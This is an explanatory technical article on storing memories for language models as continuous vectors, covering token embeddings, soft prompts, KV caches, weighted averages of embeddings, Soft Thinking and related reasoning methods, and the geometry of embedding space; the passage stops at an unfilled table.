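# Continuous-embedding memories in language models: stored vectors that match no single token

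## How a language model takes in vectors, and what a memory made of them is

A continuous-embedding memory is information kept for a language model as numbers rather than words. Someone creates a vector (an ordered list of numbers), saves it, and later puts it into the model's input where the vector for a piece of text would normally go. The technique grew out of work from 2021 on steering models with trained vectors. Researchers now also use it to compress long documents and to give assistants and software agents a record of earlier sessions. Such a record can be far shorter than the text it replaces, but people cannot read it as they would a note. Both properties follow from how a language model takes in text.

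### From text to the first layer

A language model predicts how a text continues. First, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Every token has a number in that list. For example, the documentation for Hugging Face's *Llama*, software for running Meta's Llama models, shows the tokenizer turning "Hello this is a test" into the numbers 1, 15043, 445, 338, 263 and 1243, of which the first only marks the start of the text. Later Llama models have a larger vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters per token in English text.

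These numbers are only labels, so comparing their sizes or doing arithmetic on them would be meaningless. The model uses each one only to find a row, called the token embedding, in a table called the embedding matrix. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, each row holds 4,096 numbers and the whole table holds roughly 525 million, all set during training along with the model's other weights. A text of ten tokens yields ten rows, and the rest of the model receives only those rows and their order.

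The rows then pass through 32 layers. Each layer takes one vector per position and produces a new one of the same length, and the vector that stands at a given position after a given layer is a hidden state. Positions exchange information through attention. In the notation of *MultiAlloc* (2026), where $h_{l,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, the layer multiplies that state by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

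$$q_{l,t} = W^Q_l h_{l,t}, \qquad k_{l,t} = W^K_l h_{l,t}, \qquad v_{l,t} = W^V_l h_{l,t}$$

The layer compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It then adds a weighted sum of the corresponding values to the hidden state, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query better. A small network transforms each position separately before the next layer begins. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, looks up its row, and repeats the process.

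Since no position can attend to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. Software therefore saves them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of computing them again. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a key and a value each hold 1,024 numbers, and each of the 32 layers stores one pair per token, which makes 65,536 numbers for every token. At two bytes a number, that is 131,072 bytes, sixteen times the size of the token's input embedding.

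### The vocabulary constrains only the lookup

Nothing after the lookup refers to the vocabulary. In the code of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, the function for a Llama layer takes hidden states and positions, but no token numbers. The function for the whole model takes either token numbers or a set of finished vectors. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* documentation, the model can therefore process more than the embeddings of its own vocabulary. The only formal requirement is that the input be a grid with one row for each position and as many columns as the model's vectors have numbers. Hugging Face also lets users supply vectors directly instead of token numbers.

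AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends prompt embeddings when another system, such as an image encoder or a retrieval pipeline, has already produced the vectors.

A model accepts any vector of the right length because its layers multiply their input by matrices, which works whatever the numbers are. A list of 4,095 numbers causes an error, but any list of 4,096, even a random one, produces a prediction. That prediction may be worthless, because training fitted the layers to inputs from the rows of one table, and there is no guarantee that they do anything sensible with other inputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), whose method *Soft Thinking* feeds blends of token embeddings back into a model while it reasons, treat such blends as unlike the inputs seen in training and warn that generation can collapse into repetition. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which vectors a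 model can use.

An input vector ordinarily stands for one token, but it has room for more. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has a theoretical capacity of 32,768 bits, enough to specify about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of Llama's size.

A soft token is any input vector that did not come from the embedding matrix. The idea owes much to Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They froze the weights of T5, a Google model, put a few extra vectors in front of the embedded text, and trained only those vectors. Vectors trained this way to make a frozen model perform a task or show a behaviour are called a soft prompt. For the largest T5, five such vectors contain 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion in the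 model itself. At that model size, the method, which uses 100 vectors by default, performed as well on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as retraining the whole model.

Soft tokens differ in how they relate to the vocabulary, and two terms from algebra mark the difference. Write $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$ for the token embeddings and consider the weighted sum

$$m = \alpha_1 e_1 + \alpha_2 e_2 + \dots + \alpha_n e_n$$

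If the weights can be any numbers, $m$ is a linear combination. If no weight is negative and the weights add up to one, $m$ is a mixture, or weighted average. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" were (2, 0) and (0, 2). A quarter of "cat" plus three quarters of "dog" gives the mixture (0.5, 1.5), which lies on the line segment between the two embeddings. Twice "cat" minus "dog" gives (4, −2), a linear combination that lies outside that segment. The set of all mixtures of the token embeddings is called their convex hull.

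The difference between a linear combination and a mixture is sharper in real models than in the toy case. The Llama table has about 31 times as many rows as each row has numbers. If the rows point in enough different directions, every possible vector is a linear combination of them, so we learn almost nothing about a soft token by calling it one. Being a mixture is a much stricter condition, which many soft tokens don't meet.

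### Four places where a memory can live

A memory vector is a soft token, or a vector from which soft tokens are made, saved to carry information into later use. It works like a soft prompt, but its purpose is to convey what happened or what a document contains. A system that has to remember last month's conversation could instead keep the information as text, in a saved KV cache, or in the model's weights.

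Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, sort memories into three forms. Token-level memory consists of separate, explicit units that people can inspect and edit one by one; text is the usual case, though the survey also counts image and audio units. Parametric memory sits in model parameters. Latent memory is carried in the model's internal representations, among which the survey lists KV caches, activations, hidden states and latent embeddings. The last category thus covers two of the four places:

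| Place | What a system saves | Size for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Form in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Notes, summaries, transcripts | About 4 bytes per token of English | Token-level |
| Input vectors | Soft tokens, or vectors from which to make them | 8,192 bytes per soft token | Latent |
| KV cache | Keys and values from every layer | 131,072 bytes per token | Latent |
| Weights | Altered or added parameters | About 16 billion bytes for a full copy | Parametric |

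The sizes need some care, because a single soft token can stand for many tokens of text.

Text memory is the most common form, and it goes back into the model the usual way, through the tokenizer and embedding lookup. Some systems keep extracted facts, while others keep running summaries or complete transcripts that they search when a question comes in. The advantage of text is that the user, the developer and the model all work from the same words, but it can still leave out information. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) cites a comparison on 97 questions about past conversations, in which GPT-4o scored 0.918 with the history in its context, while ChatGPT, running the same model with its own memory feature, scored 0.577. The comparison is between whole products, so it cannot show which step lost the information, but the wide gap is one reason to look beyond text memory.

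A saved KV cache, at the opposite extreme, keeps everything the layers computed about a text. Kfir and Kfir propose storing one cache for each past session and restoring it when a question arrives. If the model, the positions and the preceding text are the same, restoring the cache gives the same result as processing the session again, apart from rounding. For a user who produces 30,000 tokens a day, they calculate that the caches would take up between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes a year, depending on the model, compared with about 49 megabytes for the raw text. They also keep the text as the authoritative copy, because changing the model makes the cache useless.

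The cache can also hold vectors that no text produced. *ActiveMem* (2026) describes a controller that computes a memory vector and attaches it to the keys and values of selected middle layers. This vector is also latent memory, but it is not a soft token, because it never passes through the input.

Hu and colleagues note that storing a new memory in a model's weights requires retraining, which is expensive and tends to damage older memories. They consider the weights better suited to large bodies of domain knowledge than to personal details. Add-on modules, which leave the original parameters unchanged, reduce the problem because an operator can remove or replace them.

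Continuous-embedding memories are latent memories that enter the model at its input, which has the practical advantage that no layer needs altering. In *Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026), a frozen encoder turns each document into a single stored vector. For each question, a trained module combines the stored vectors into 16 soft tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the model's token embeddings, and places them before the text of the question. The frozen model processes them with its existing attention. With 16 soft tokens, the system checked factual claims in the FactKG benchmark with 84.33% accuracy, against 80.43% when the same model received all the source documents as text. On PubMedQA, where the sources are four short abstracts, it scored only 59%, eight points below several text-based methods. Soft tokens can evidently convey usable information, but they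 can also lose what a few hundred words of plain text would have kept.

The vector a system stores may differ from the one it feeds into the model, so the definition of a memory vector covers both. Memorilla stores document embeddings and makes soft tokens from them on demand. *ElasticMem* (2026) stores hidden states from earlier text, selects some of them, and passes them through a trained projection into the input space. It uses a projection because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, hidden states and token embeddings occupy different spaces in larger models. A hidden state may therefore mean little as an input, even though it has the right number of dimensions.

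A memory that enters at the input is also limited in what it can put in the cache. One soft token has 4,096 numbers, and from these the layers must compute all 65,536 numbers cached for that position. The soft token can therefore produce only the combinations that the model's weights derive from it, while a memory written straight into the cache can set those numbers independently.

### Making a vector, and reading one

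There are three main ways to make a memory vector. The simplest is to average token embeddings, equally or with weights. Soft Thinking, for example, weights them by the model's probabilities for the next token. The second is optimisation, which starts from some vector and adjusts its numbers in small steps until the frozen model, given that vector, produces the wanted text. Kuratov and colleagues store a passage this way. The third is to train an encoder on many texts so that it can turn a new one into vectors without a fresh optimisation, as Memorilla and earlier systems called in-context autoencoders do.

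Averaging token vectors with non-negative weights that sum to one always gives a mixture, and whoever made it has a list of the tokens and their shares. Optimisation and encoding produce no such list. People who use these methods judge a vector by whether the model answers the question or reproduces the passage. The words of a written note inform a person as well as the model, but a vector can work even if nobody can read it. Lester and colleagues found their trained prompts effective but could not interpret them, beyond traces of the words from which training had started. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that the individual numbers in such representations do not correspond in any straightforward way to features that people can interpret. People therefore cannot read a vector number by number, as they read a sentence word by word. It is still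 an open question whether a vector that works also has content that someone could read by a less direct method.

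## Weighted averages of token embeddings

Averaging is the only one of the three ways to make a memory vector that needs no training. If $p_i$ is the weight of the token embedding $e_i$, the mixture is

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i e_i, \qquad p_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = 1$$

Suppose a model is about to name a colour. It gives "red" a probability of 0.5, "green" 0.3 and "blue" 0.2, and their embeddings are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 2). The first number of the weighted average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.6, and the second is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.0. The model receives only (1.6, 1.0) as its next input, without the three words or their probabilities.

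### What averaging loses

Different weights can give the same average. If four tokens have the embeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), then averaging the first two, the last two or all four equally gives (0, 0). Neither a model that receives this vector nor a person who finds it in storage can determine which weights produced it.

Real embedding tables have the same property on a much larger scale. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SofT-GRPO* that a model has far more tokens than its vectors have numbers, so many sets of weights produce the same vector. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an average uses about 128,000 weights, one per token, and the resulting vector has 4,096 numbers. If every token has a positive weight, the weights can change in roughly 124,000 independent ways without changing the vector.

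Averaging also discards the order of the tokens and their total number. The sentences "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same tokens and so have the same average, and repeating a text doesn't change its average. This loss matters a great deal when a mixture is supposed to stand for a passage, but hardly at all when it stands for a single next word.

### Recovering the tokens from a mixture

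The tokens and their weights are more likely to be recoverable from the average when only a few tokens have nonzero weight. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* gives the general form of the relevant theorem, which comes from compressive sensing, a branch of signal processing. Applied to embeddings, the theorem is that if every set of $2s$ token embeddings is linearly independent, meaning that no embedding in the set is a weighted sum of the others, then no two different combinations of $s$ or fewer tokens give the same vector. If two such combinations were equal, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2s$ embeddings that equals zero even though its weights are not all zero, which linear independence rules out.

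The four-token example fails this condition because $s = 2$ requires four independent vectors, and a plane can have at most two. In 4,096 dimensions, up to 4,096 vectors can be independent, so a mixture of 2,048 tokens could in principle have a unique decomposition. It would be unique only among mixtures of at most 2,048 tokens. The same vector may also be a mixture of 50,000 tokens, so identifying the original mixture requires knowing beforehand that it used few tokens.

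Finding the decomposition is a separate problem. Searching for the smallest set of tokens is intractable in general, and the usual substitute, linear programming, succeeds only for smaller sets. *How little data is enough?* describes thresholds that David Donoho and Jared Tanner derived for the number of ingredients in a mixture when the matrix is random. Recovery almost always works below the threshold and almost always fails above it. Embedding tables are not random, and related words such as "apple" and "apples" tend to have similar embeddings, so a small rounding error could cause one to be mistaken for the other. Still, the methods in this section typically mix between five and thirty tokens, which is few for a space of thousands of dimensions, so someone with the exact vector and the right table should usually be able to identify them. Adding random noise prevents this. Zheng and colleagues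 show that the resulting vector is almost certainly no longer a mixture of any small set of tokens.

### Why averages are short

Suppose $k$ embeddings each have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. In the squared length of their average, all products of two different embeddings vanish, which leaves

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert e_i \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert e \rVert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

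The average of four orthogonal unit-length embeddings has length 0.5, and the average of a hundred has length 0.1. With unequal weights $p_i$, the length is $\sqrt{\sum p_i^2}$, so a 0.9/0.1 mixture of two embeddings has length 0.91 and a 0.6/0.4 mixture has length 0.72.

Treating embeddings as perpendicular is a fair first approximation in high dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* describes the Welch bound, which implies that the largest cosine among 128,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions must be at least about 0.015, a very low minimum. Embeddings that share a common direction shrink less when averaged. If every pair has a cosine of 0.1, the average of a hundred unit-length embeddings has length 0.33, compared with 0.1 if they were perpendicular.

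The model's normalisation layers partly correct for the short length of an averaged embedding. A Llama layer rescales a copy of each vector to a standard size before attention, and again before the feed-forward network. The first layer therefore computes practically the same query, key and value from a vector as from a copy half as long. But the layer then adds its output to the original, unscaled vector. If that output has length 1, it is as long as a full embedding and ten times as long as the average of a hundred, so after a single layer the average makes up only a small part of the sum.

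Normalisation cannot restore each embedding's original strength either. If we rescale the average of a hundred embeddings to length 1, each token still contributes only a tenth of its original length, and the other 99 act as interference.

Diffusion language models fill in a block of masked positions over several passes, and they ordinarily discard their predictions for positions that they leave unfilled. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) turn each discarded prediction into a weighted average of token embeddings and carry it over to the next pass. Simply adding this average to the mask embedding would give an input of the wrong magnitude, so they interpolate between the two with weights that sum to one. Models that they fine-tuned for such inputs gained 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy.

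### Between apples and bananas

A model without such fine-tuning may not be able to process a blend of two words sensibly. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, using six open models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. They moved in small steps from the embedding of "apples" to that of "bananas", inserted each intermediate vector into a short prompt, and recorded the next-token probabilities.

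When asked whether the blend was red, Llama 3 shifted smoothly from yes to no as the share of bananas grew. When asked whether the blend was a fruit, it answered yes at every step. Given the start of a sentence about the blend's most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral continued with "green" near the middle of the range, as did Gemma 2 to some extent. A request to repeat the word produced only tokens related to apples and bananas, so the blend was not simply the embedding of some third fruit.

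In a larger test, Marro and colleagues took 50 pairs of related objects and asked four yes-or-no questions about each pair. One question was about a property that both objects have, one was about a property that neither has, and two were about properties that only one has. They interpolated between the two objects in 40 steps and compared the steepest change in the answer with the total change. The answers of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 switched more abruptly than those of the other models.

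The smooth change from "yes" to "no" is weak evidence of meaning, because a neural network computes a continuous function and any path from one answer to the other must pass through intermediate values. The constant "yes" to the question about fruit is more informative, since it suggests that the region between two related words retains what they have in common. Marro and colleagues take "green" as a sign that the models have a concept of a fruit in between. A more modest explanation is that green is also a shared property, since many apples and all unripe bananas are green. Under either explanation, the output in the middle does not look like an average of the outputs at the two ends.

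### From debating models to Soft Thinking

Researchers had by then already used mixtures to pass information between models. In 2023 Pham, Liu and colleagues, in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, had language models debate reasoning problems without exchanging words. In their method, CIPHER, a debater produces at each step the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings, and the other debaters receive the resulting vectors as part of their prompt in the next round. Pham and colleagues stayed inside the convex hull because they feared that models could not handle anything outside it, although models can in fact use some trained vectors that lie elsewhere. At the end, the software replaces each vector with its nearest token. (In the colour example above that would be "green", although "red" has the largest weight.)

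On five sets of reasoning questions, CIPHER scored 0.5 to 5.0% higher than the same debate in ordinary language. The test used 200 questions from each of the larger sets, so a 0.5% gain on one of those sets is a single question.

Soft Thinking, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, applies the same average to a model's own reasoning. Many current models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Ordinarily the software draws one token at random from the model's probabilities at each step and feeds it back. Soft Thinking replaces the draw as follows:

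1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The software keeps the likeliest tokens, 10 or 15 in the best-performing settings, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.
3. It averages the embeddings of these tokens with the probabilities as weights.
4. The average becomes the next input, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the likeliest token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the model switches to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

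Another rule, Cold Stop, can end the reasoning sooner. At each step the software computes the entropy $H = -\sum p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. If the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of steps, between 128 and 1,024 in the experiments, the software inserts the end marker itself. Zhang and colleagues added the rule because models tended to repeat themselves without it.

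They compared the method with ordinary sampling on three models. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks and on three coding benchmarks, together with the change in tokens per correct solution.

| Model | Maths and science | Tokens | Coding | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.84% → 86.32% | −11.6% | 85.70% → 86.18% | −16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.32% → 83.03% | −22.4% | 83.23% → 84.13% | −19.1% |
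| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.31% → 82.42% | −17.9% | 83.14% → 83.84% | −16.3% |

The gains in accuracy are small, and they may be overstated because Zhang and colleagues tried several settings of Cold Stop and reported the best. The largest single gain was on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where QwQ-32B rose from 76.88% to 83.33%. The competition has 30 problems, so 83.33% is 25 correct answers, one more than the same model solved when the software always chose the most likely token.

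More seriously, the paper's own comparison suggests that the averages may not be responsible for the gains. Without Cold Stop, which ends reasoning early when the model is confident, Soft Thinking scored 73.33% on AIME and 56.98% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, below ordinary sampling's 76.88% and 62.00%. Ordinary sampling had no such stopping rule, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of stopping early.

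### The dispute over parallel reasoning

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for why mixtures should help, namely that a mixture keeps several lines of reasoning open where a sampled token commits the model to one. Their argument starts from an exact formula. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the sum over every possible next token $t$, and they approximate that sum by a single run on the average embedding:

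$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t) \;\approx\; p\Big(y \;\Big|\; x,\ \sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\, e_t\Big)$$

They then repeat the approximation at every later step. The two sides are equal if the output depends linearly on the input vector, so that an input halfway between two others gives an output halfway between theirs. Language models have many non-linear steps, and the green fruit example shows how far the output for a midpoint can be from the average of the two outputs. Zheng and colleagues otherwise accept the argument, but concede that the approximation fails when the probabilities are widely spread, which is when the model is uncertain and would benefit most from keeping several possible tokens.

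*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) summarises a proof by Zhu and colleagues that parallel search with continuous vectors is possible. The task is to determine whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. A two-layer model that reasons in continuous vectors can solve it in a number of steps proportional to the number of points $n$, compared with $n^2$ for a model that reasons in tokens. Training on the task did produce superpositions, vectors that represent several search paths at once. But results from a small model trained to search graphs are weak evidence about a large model that has only ever received ordinary tokens while reasoning.

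In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) first ran Soft Thinking on three 32-billion-parameter models of the latter kind, using Zhang and colleagues' software. Across eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking averaged 72.13%, 80.06% and 79.21% on the three models, compared with 78.50%, 82.35% and 82.99% for ordinary sampling. Their description of the plain method does not include Cold Stop, which may partly explain why their results differ from the earlier ones.

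They then looked for the second line of reasoning in nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's work on AIME problems. At each step, they compared the model's prediction after the full mixture with its predictions after the most likely token alone and after the second most likely token alone. The prediction after the mixture was almost the same as the one after the most likely token, and it often had almost nothing in common with the one after the second most likely token.

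By itself, this might only reflect that most mixtures consist almost entirely of one token. So Wu and colleagues also selected steps where the two leading tokens pointed to quite different continuations, and set their weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state after each layer into a list of likely tokens, to check how much of each continuation was present. Both grew during the first two or three layers. In later layers, the first token's continuation became dominant and the second's faded.

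One weakness of the test is that the token with the larger weight was also the one the model had ranked first, so the second token may have lost because it fitted the context less well, not because it had less weight. This makes little difference to the question of parallel reasoning, since only one line of reasoning continues in either case. The finding is compatible with that of Marro and colleagues because apples and bananas are similar enough for one continuation to suit both, whereas Wu and colleagues chose tokens whose continuations conflict.

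A model that follows the most likely token at every step behaves much as it would if the software picked that token each time. Wu and colleagues found that reasoning under Soft Thinking resembled this greedy reasoning more closely than sampled reasoning did. They attribute the lower scores to this resemblance, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

### Adding noise, and training the model

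The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to make the weights random. They take the logarithm of each probability, add a number $g_i$ drawn from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and convert the results back into weights:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log p_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big((g_k + \log p_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the weights are. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.1. At $\tau = 0.5$, the value Wu and colleagues used, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, so the second token now has the larger weight.

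With this change the three models averaged 79.55%, 83.04% and 83.41%, which is 0.4 to 1.1 points above ordinary sampling. The improvement is evidence that mixtures need not hurt performance, but it does not show that the models reason in parallel. Because of a known property of the Gumbel distribution, the token with the largest weight has exactly the same distribution as a token sampled in the usual way. The new input is therefore an ordinarily sampled token with some of its competitors blended in. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to the richer input and maintain that existing models cannot reason in parallel.

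Butt and colleagues trained models to work with soft tokens using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The attempts must differ, but plain Soft Thinking produces the same one every time. They therefore add random noise to each mixture, about a third the size of a typical embedding, so the result is no longer strictly a weighted average.

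On math problems, their models did about as well as models trained with ordinary tokens when given one attempt, and better when given 32 attempts with only one needing to be correct. After training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 97.9% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 94.1% for the version trained with ordinary tokens and 96.8% for the model before this training.

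The trained models did best, however, when they reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time, and Butt and colleagues could not confirm the benefit that Zhang and colleagues had reported for untrained models. Much of the benefit of soft training was that it preserved existing ability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.4% on the harder MATH-500 problems before this training. Training on GSM8K with ordinary tokens cut the score to 20.2%, while training with soft tokens left it at 44.7%.

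Two other methods use mixtures only during training. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) uses them to widen a model's exploration during reinforcement learning. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) blends them with the embeddings of the correct tokens while a model learns from worked solutions.

SofT-GRPO uses mixtures at test time. Zheng and colleagues add Gumbel noise to the probabilities rather than to the finished vector, so every input remains a mixture of token embeddings and training can assign credit to each token's probability. They compared three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters trained with SofT-GRPO with the same models trained by standard reinforcement learning on tokens. With SofT-GRPO, average accuracy on a single attempt was a negligible 0.13 points higher, and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher.

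SofT-GRPO achieved these results by mixing at most five tokens at a temperature of 0.1. In the two-token example above, that temperature would turn the weights into 0.007 and 0.993, so the mixture would be almost identical to one token's embedding. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25 or stopped excluding unlikely tokens.

After training, they observed some mixtures with high weights on both "Yeah" and "No", which they take as a sign that the model keeps several reasoning paths open. The weights alone cannot establish this, because Wu and colleagues also gave their models both tokens, and the second faded within the later layers. The same layer-by-layer test could show whether it also fades in a model trained on mixtures. On present evidence, parallel reasoning is possible for a model trained to do it on a suitable task, unlikely in models trained only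 on ordinary tokens, and unproven for cases in between.

### What changes when someone saves a mixture

All these methods normally use a mixture immediately and then discard it. In Soft Thinking, the software deletes the vector's keys and values when the answer is complete. CIPHER keeps its vectors in the prompt for later rounds, but only until the debate ends. The benchmark results therefore provide little evidence of how well mixtures would work as memories, because they only measure this short-term use.

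While a model reasons, the question and all earlier steps are still in its cache, so each mixture of token embeddings only has to contribute the next step. A system that loads the same vector from memory a week later may have none of that context. For example, a mixture of 0.5 "red", 0.3 "green" and 0.2 "blue" is useful in the middle of a sentence about a particular car, but nearly useless without that sentence.

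A mixture of ten tokens can be saved either as a vector or as a list of token numbers and weights. At Llama's size, the vector takes up 8,192 bytes. The list takes about 60 bytes, if each token number has four bytes and each weight two. The list is the better record in almost every respect. People can read it, nobody has to solve the decomposition problem, and the system can rebuild the vector from it when needed. The list also still works with a different model if the tokenizer is the same, whereas a saved vector fits only the embedding table it came from. Pham and colleagues use this property of lists when their debaters have different embedding tables, applying the same weights to the receiver's table.

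Storing one mixture per reasoning step saves no space, whether each mixture is kept as a list of tokens or as a vector. QwQ-32B took an average of 5,719 steps to reach a correct solution in mathematics and science. Those steps would take up roughly 23 kilobytes as ordinary text, about 340 kilobytes as lists of ten tokens, and about 47 megabytes as vectors of Llama's size. Saving space would require merging many steps into one vector, which loses their order and, if the embeddings are close to perpendicular, reduces the vector's magnitude by a factor of up to 76.

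Averaging far fewer tokens can also cause problems. When Zhang and colleagues gave QwQ-32B an equal average of the five likeliest tokens at each step, instead of a weighted one, it solved 2 of the 30 AIME problems. This test is harsher than reading back a single memory, because errors accumulate over thousands of steps. But the five tokens were all candidates for the same position in the text, so they had much more in common than the tokens of a stored passage would.

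## Vectors that are not averages of tokens

Optimisation and trained encoders can produce vectors that are not weighted averages of token embeddings. These vectors are still linear combinations of token embeddings, but that does not distinguish them from random noise.

### A recipe for every vector

The three colours from the previous section show why. Their embeddings were (4, 0) for "red", (0, 2) for "green" and (−2, 2) for "blue". The vector (6, 5) equals 1.5 "red" plus 2.5 "green". It also equals 2 "red" plus 1.5 "green" plus 1 "blue", and 1 "red" plus 3.5 "green" minus 1 "blue". Every other two-dimensional vector can also be written as a weighted sum of the three in infinitely many ways, because "red" and "green" point in different directions and their weighted sums already cover the whole plane. The same is true of a real embedding matrix with 4,096 columns if it has full rank, meaning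 that 4,096 of its rows are linearly independent.

A mixture, by contrast, has to lie in the triangle whose corners are the three embeddings. The vector (6, 5) does not, because the first number of a mixture can't exceed 4, the largest first number among the tokens. In general, a vector $v$ lies outside the convex hull exactly when there is some direction $w$ in which it reaches further than every token embedding:

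$$w \cdot v > \max_i \; w \cdot e_i$$

For (6, 5), the direction (1, 0) will do. One consequence is that no mixture is longer than the longest token embedding.

Models can use input vectors outside the convex hull of their token embeddings without extra training of vectors. *Soft Teacher Forcing* points out that hidden states, which some reasoning methods feed back as inputs, are not probability-weighted averages of token embeddings. In its experiments, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fine-tuned to use such averages solved 44.70% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 21.00% when hidden states replaced them.

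Optimisation can leave the hull too. Each step moves the vector $z$ a little in whatever direction reduces the error $L$:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \nabla L(z)$$

This rule does not keep $z$ inside the hull, even if $z$ started as a token embedding. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) trains soft prompts this way and cites earlier work by Bailey and colleagues, who found that such vectors are unlike the embeddings of the vocabulary. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports that in five models, the trained vectors had a median cosine of only 0.25 to 0.34 with the token embeddings they started from. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the cosine was 0.999.

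A vector that has a low cosine with individual token embeddings can still lie inside the hull. For example, the average of ten perpendicular embeddings of equal length is inside the hull, but its cosine with each of them is only 0.32. Only checking the inequality above would show whether a given vector is outside.

### Where the tokens are

Matthew Watkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, measured the positions of the 50,257 token embeddings in GPT-J, an open model from 2021 whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Almost all the embeddings have a length close to 2. Their mean is 1.718 from the origin, and about 95% of the embeddings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from this mean. Watkins described the region they occupy as the intersection of two thin shells, one around the origin and one around the mean.

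Readers pointed out that the shells are less special than they look. In thousands of dimensions, the points of a single bell-shaped random cloud all lie at nearly the same distance from any given point, including the cloud's centre. A commenter, leogao, reproduced both shells with 10,000 random points, and Watkins accepted the correction. The measurements fit this account well. If a token's offset from the mean has length 1 and is perpendicular to the mean, the embedding has length $\sqrt{1.718^2 + 1^2} = 1.99$. Two tokens whose offsets are perpendicular to each other are $\sqrt{2} = 1.414$ apart, and the average distance among 10 million random pairs was 1.419.

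Another commenter, Dmitry Vaintrob, found the size of the mean more surprising, since random vectors would almost cancel out when averaged. In GPT-J, two typical tokens have a cosine of about 0.75, so an average of many tokens stays long, and even the average of the whole vocabulary has length 1.718. Averaging shrinks the offset from the mean, which is the part that distinguishes one token from another.

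The same measurements give an idea of the hull's size. No embedding lies more than about 1.3 from the mean, so no mixture does either, and in most directions the hull ends much sooner. If the offsets pointed in random directions, a typical token would reach only 1/64, or 0.016, from the mean along any given line, and the furthest of the 50,257 tokens would reach about 0.07. The real offsets are less evenly spread, but the estimate suggests that a random point at a tenth of a token's usual distance from the mean is outside the hull.

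### A test for a smooth surface

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests on four open models whether token embeddings lie near a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. Much research on high-dimensional data assumes that the data do. If token embeddings did, we might be able to judge whether a model can use a memory vector by measuring the vector's distance from that surface.

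For each token, they counted the tokens $N(r)$ within a distance $r$. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius gives four times as many points, and in a solid ball it gives eight times as many. On a smooth surface of $d$ dimensions the count grows as $r^d$, so that

$$\log N(r) = d \log r + \text{constant}$$

and a plot of one logarithm against the other is a straight line with slope $d$. A statistically significant change in the slope is evidence against a manifold around that token. Robinson and colleagues also tested a more permissive structure, the fiber bundle, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but not to rise.

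| Model | Tokens | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fiber bundle (smaller radius, larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
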